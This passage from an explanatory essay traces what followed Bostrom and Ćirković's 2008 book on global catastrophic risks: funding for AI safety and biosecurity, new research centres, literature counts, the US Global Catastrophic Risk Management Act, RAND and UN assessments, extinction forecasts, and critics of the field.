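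The case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because it doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad seems to come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

The package also shows how far spending priorities can differ from the size of the risks. Shulman and Thornley use estimates of 10% for the existential risk from AI over the next century and 3% for that from engineered pandemics. Yet about $300 billion of their itemised costs is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI.

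*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even on the low estimates of danger it attributes to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. It calls current underinvestment "colossal". But the calculation assumes that the payment buys complete safety. It therefore gives the most that safety could be worth, and is little help in estimating what another billion dollars of research would achieve.

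### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on these risks. It directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Technical AI safety research received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The $157 million excludes its other AI work, such as grants on governance. For biosecurity, the Longterm Wiki lists only a running total of more than $260 million across over 140 grants.

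Coefficient still funds work against the present causes of death that the editors worried about. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants for people and farm animals in 2025. The sums are rising sharply. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient and its main donor, Good Ventures, had committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. The total averages $1.5 billion a year, nearly ten times what Coefficient spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

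Other funders divide their money very differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, gave about 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Pandemics would look badly neglected from those shares alone.

Government funding changes the comparison. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years to reduce biological risks, though a request is not spending. Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind Join UK’s New AI Biosecurity Mission* that Britain had launched a £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity. That money counts towards both risks, and also towards medical research.

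None of these figures is the total spent on any one risk, so they aren't enough for a calculation like Posner's. Dividing Coefficient's $157 million by $10 trillion of damage would imply a yearly chance of AI catastrophe of about 1 in 64,000, but the $157 million leaves out what governments, other donors and AI companies spend on safety.

The amounts also depend on how rich the donors are. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of AI safety money depended on two companies going public. A rise in their share prices could increase funding even if the risk and what researchers could do about it stayed the same.

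Even complete funding totals would not show how much good an extra dollar could do. Coefficient Giving says it has historically tried to equalise marginal returns by moving money to areas where an extra dollar would do more good. It expanded its technical AI safety grants in 2025 largely because more capable models had made experiments more useful and researchers now lacked money and staff more than ideas.

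It also admits that this approach can miss good opportunities that don't exist yet. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project to train software engineers for AI safety, though nobody could have reliably estimated the return at the time. The project became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

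## What did the call for a field lead to?

On the last page of their introduction, Bostrom and Ćirković asked for a stronger community of risk researchers from many disciplines and countries, one that included the officials who would have to act. Such a community now exists, and governments have adopted some of its vocabulary. It is harder to say how much of this the book caused, because Bostrom's institute opened three years before publication and some founders of later centres had worried about extinction for years.

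### The conference and the centres

The most direct result was the conference in Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute launched the book on the first evening. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* page, the topics ranged from nuclear terrorism and supernovae to biodiversity loss, and scholars discussed the problems of method they shared. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) documents a day of policy discussion that followed on 21 July.

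In one of the talks, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener presented "The Tragedy of the Uncommons", and he published a paper on the idea in 2016. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), Wiener argues that people neglect rare catastrophes because they find it hard to picture what they have never experienced, and because an enormous death toll moves them less than the details of one death. He also argues that ordinary legal deterrents fail for such catastrophes.

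The book had a warm reception. Bostrom and Ćirković quote *Nature* on their website as calling it "a mine of peer-reviewed information". Seth Baum, in a review for the journal *Risk Analysis*, called it an "invaluable resource" and thought he saw a new field emerging. He also found that references were missing and that some chapters were more authoritative than others. He thought the most glaring gaps were biodiversity, among the dangers, and systematic ways of collecting expert opinion, among the methods. One example is the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. He wanted a sequel about what to do about the risks.

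In 2011 Baum and the risk analyst Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank named after the book's term. Baum's review shows that he admired the book, but he was already working on the subject, so he might have founded the institute anyway.

The book's link to Cambridge is looser. Martin Rees, who wrote the book's foreword, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, but he had already published his own warning in 2003. He later stressed planning for biological and cyber catastrophes in the opening text of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a many-author introduction much like the 2008 book.

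The Swedish financier László Szombatfalvy set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. Stuart Armstrong, who worked under Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, co-wrote its 2015 report. The foundation's priorities have since moved away from Bostrom's. Its latest report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids, and AI appears in its contents list only in connection with military decision-making.

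### Counting the literature

Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic count of the field's publications. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cited the same works, assuming that papers with similar reference lists probably belong to the same line of research. A shared reference counted for less if many other papers cited it.

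The search returned many irrelevant documents because people also use "existential risk" for a threat to a patient or an industry. The researchers read titles and abstracts, removed whole groups unrelated to global catastrophe, and kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The clusters cover the field's founding texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology, and they still contain some false positives. Roughly half of the original results had no meaningful overlap in references with the main group, so the researchers checked those by hand.

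Annual output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A separate bibliography that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend, so passing uses of the phrase probably don't explain the growth. Sundaram and Mani's count, from the commercial catalogue Scopus, is far smaller. Jehn and colleagues consider the two catalogues similar in scope, so the difference probably comes from how the documents were searched. Jehn and colleagues counted a document if either phrase appeared anywhere in its available text, whereas Scopus searches usually cover titles, abstracts and keywords.

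Jehn and colleagues credit the 2008 book with bringing the term "global catastrophic risk" to prominence, and say that later writers almost always use it in the spirit of the book. They call the book's definition the most widely cited and "perhaps vaguest". This is good evidence that the book spread the term, but weaker evidence that it produced new research, since someone already studying pandemics could adopt the phrase without changing what they studied.

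The word search also misses a lot of research. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own because its specialists, whose literature predates the term by decades, mostly don't use the term. Much technical work on AI appears on internet forums that OpenAlex does not cover. Ecosystem collapse is surprisingly rare in the results, so the gap Baum noticed in the book persists in the field.

### The American law

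The term "global catastrophic risk" entered American law in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), cited the Global Challenges Foundation's 2021 report for its list of dangers, including the abuse of AI. The foundation has ties to Bostrom's institute, but the committee also relied on a forecast by American intelligence analysts.

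As codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, the Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year, and then every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a comprehensive list of threats, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall. The Act's examples of threats include "emerging technologies" but do not mention AI by name. Its definition of existential risk covers only extinction, so a permanent world tyranny would not count.

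The Senate committee wanted the President to set up an interagency committee and to report on whether the government could keep operating during each kind of catastrophe. Congress left both requirements out of the final law. Instead, the Secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the work with officials from more than a dozen other departments and agencies. The law gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate.

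The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the first assessment from RAND, a research organisation. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its release to about the end of October 2024, some ten months after the deadline. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the literature on six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, but expected the risk from asteroids and volcanoes to stay level or fall.

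Willis and colleagues treated AI as a danger in its own right. They wrote that it could worsen nuclear, biological and climate risks, destabilise institutions and perhaps leave people with little control over their future. But they found little evidence or rigorous modelling for estimating how likely any of this was. Their possible remedies included pausing AI development until safety protocols existed. They marked recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable" because the ways such a catastrophe might happen were too uncertain.

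The assessment's summary gives only the direction in which the risk is changing, although Congress had asked for an estimate of the total risk. The authors explain in a separate section why they do not focus on probabilities. That may be sensible, but it leaves unresolved the comparison between dangers that Bostrom and Ćirković had wanted.

The Act also requires federal emergency planners to add an annex to their plans on how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. They must assume that power, transport, water and communications have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. Some participants at the 2008 conference recommended a similar approach, preparing for categories of disaster rather than for each type separately.

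FEMA must then test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for adding the annex, so the later deadlines don't start until it exists. There is no clear public sign that the government has finished any of these steps. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reports that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum in September 2026 that essentially redefines the agency's central task.

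### The United Nations

The UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) had taken up the subject by 2023. Its definition of existential risk, quoted by Willis and colleagues, is broader than the American one because it covers "the irreversible end of development" as well as human extinction. UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) examines how hazards turn into global and existential catastrophes, and starts from the idea that human choices drive risk. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation, paid for the report's literature review and survey. As with the Senate, researchers from the field contributed to the result. The credits include Shahar Avin, whose scheme for classifying catastrophes came out of the Cambridge centre.

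The UN office can advise governments but can't make them act. In 2024, UN member states mentioned existential risks in their Pact for the Future, though Jehn and colleagues say that much of it remains at the planning stage. They also cite a 2020 search of the UN's digital library by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson. In that search, 69% of the references to existential hazards concerned nuclear war, which the UN was already worrying about long before 2008.

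### Forecasts in 2008 and since

Bostrom and Ćirković asked for better forecasting, and the conference provided a crude start. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected participants' best guesses about the chances of disasters before 2100. The median guess for human extinction from any cause was 19%. The medians for extinction by specific causes were 5% for AI, 5% for molecular nanotechnology weapons, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one.

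The chance that participants gave to an AI disaster fell unusually little as the death toll rose, from 10% for at least a million deaths to 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. For natural pandemics, the chance fell from 60% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion. Participants seem to have thought, as the editors did of Yudkowsky's scenario, that a very large AI disaster would probably leave no survivors.

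Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the figures cautiously. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe are not a random sample. The questions were also imprecise. HIV/AIDS was already killing nearly 3 million people a year, so the 60% estimate for a natural pandemic with a million deaths was too low, unless participants took the question to mean a new disease.

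The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much more careful. Ezra Karger and colleagues recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams over several months.

| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100 from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | 19% | 5% |
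| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.38% |

The lower figures came from different people, so they don't show that the world became safer. The tournament also counted a fall below 5,000 survivors as extinction, which should have raised its figures slightly. More worryingly, months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters about AI.

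In 2025 the organisers checked some forecasts that had come due. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI, the superforecasters by more. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' very low estimate of the danger, but it does not prove them wrong, because fast progress and extinction are separate questions. The organisers found little sign that people who did well on short-range questions were more or less worried about extinction than others.

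The introduction also suggested prediction markets. Nobody would be left to collect on a bet about extinction, which is the drawback Baum also saw in insurance. Prediction markets could still work for earlier warning signs.

### Warning signs, remedies and priorities

Researchers have made uneven progress on the measures and warning signs that the editors wanted. Willis and colleagues estimated that a super-eruption happens about once in 15,000 years and that an asteroid about 3 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 10 million years. But the estimates they found for the probability of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%, which is so wide that it is almost useless for planning.

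Work on remedies has probably gone best for food. Jehn and colleagues trace a cluster of research on food security, which began around 2015, directly to the field's founding texts. Its researchers study how to feed people if the sun dims, for instance by farming seaweed after a nuclear war. In one model of the world food trade, catastrophes that blocked sunlight did considerably more damage than those that destroyed infrastructure. This develops the editors' old point that one store of grain would help against several dangers. (Jehn himself works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which does much of this research, though the growth of the cluster is easy enough to check.)

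Existential risk has received the special attention the editors asked for, and most of all the risk from AI. About a quarter of the field's publications each year are about AI, and nearly all the other clusters of research discuss it.

The editors' call for more reflective priorities has had mixed results. Some funders now compare marginal returns. Willis and colleagues sort dangers by how far the damage would reach and how good the evidence is. They recommend that governments plan in detail where the evidence is adequate and fund research where it is not. This rule is reasonable for a government, but it could favour familiar dangers, a bias the editors called scientism. Willis and colleagues partly guard against this by also recommending plans that can cope with uncertainty that research will not remove.

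### Setbacks and critics

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The institute did not obviously lack donors, since Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million in 2018. The field lost its oldest centre, but the closure is better evidence about the institute's place in the university than about demand for the research.

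Governments still mostly deal with one hazard at a time. Jehn and colleagues note that most agencies are responsible for specific hazards, and that the usual charts for ranking national risks can hide the difference between a local disaster and a global one. In its summary of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report, the World Academy of Art and Science notes that countries coordinate their response to asteroids but lack comparable arrangements for other risks. Some participants in the 2008 survey discussed a global body for catastrophic risk, like the UN's climate panel. In 2025, Jehn and colleagues were still recommending regular assessments on that model.

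The community is also narrower than the editors hoped. Authors in the United States and Britain produce about 60% of the publications, and few authors live outside the rich countries of the OECD. About three-quarters of the authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. The field has no journal of its own, and almost all its conferences take place in the same two countries, which makes it hard for others to join.

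Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that this narrowness affects the field's conclusions. In *Democratising Risk*, they describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, a strong concern for the far future and a morality of maximising total value. Someone with these views may count a failure to settle space as an existential catastrophe, while most people would not. Cremer and Kemp object that a small, unrepresentative group is defining dangers to everyone and leans towards technical fixes. They want a more diverse field and more democratic ways of deciding what to do about the risks.

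One reply is that the practical case doesn't depend on those values. Baum argued in 2015 that concern for the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophe, and Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculation for the United States. People who disagree about space settlement can still agree to track asteroids. This reply is weaker when the measures are costly or the danger is mainly to people not yet born, because the choice of values can then determine whether the measures are justified.

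Another reply is that the field has broadened. Transhumanism accounts for only one of Jehn and colleagues' ten clusters, and the field now includes work on food, climate and governance as well as the early philosophy. The editors of a 2024 anthology of the field's texts reprinted Cremer and Kemp's paper as its second chapter, so the field has hardly shut out its critics. Kemp also co-wrote the bibliometric review, so it isn't an independent test of his charge, though anyone can repeat its counts of countries and names. Those counts support the complaint about who belongs to the field, but they can't show whether a more varied group would have judged the risks differently.
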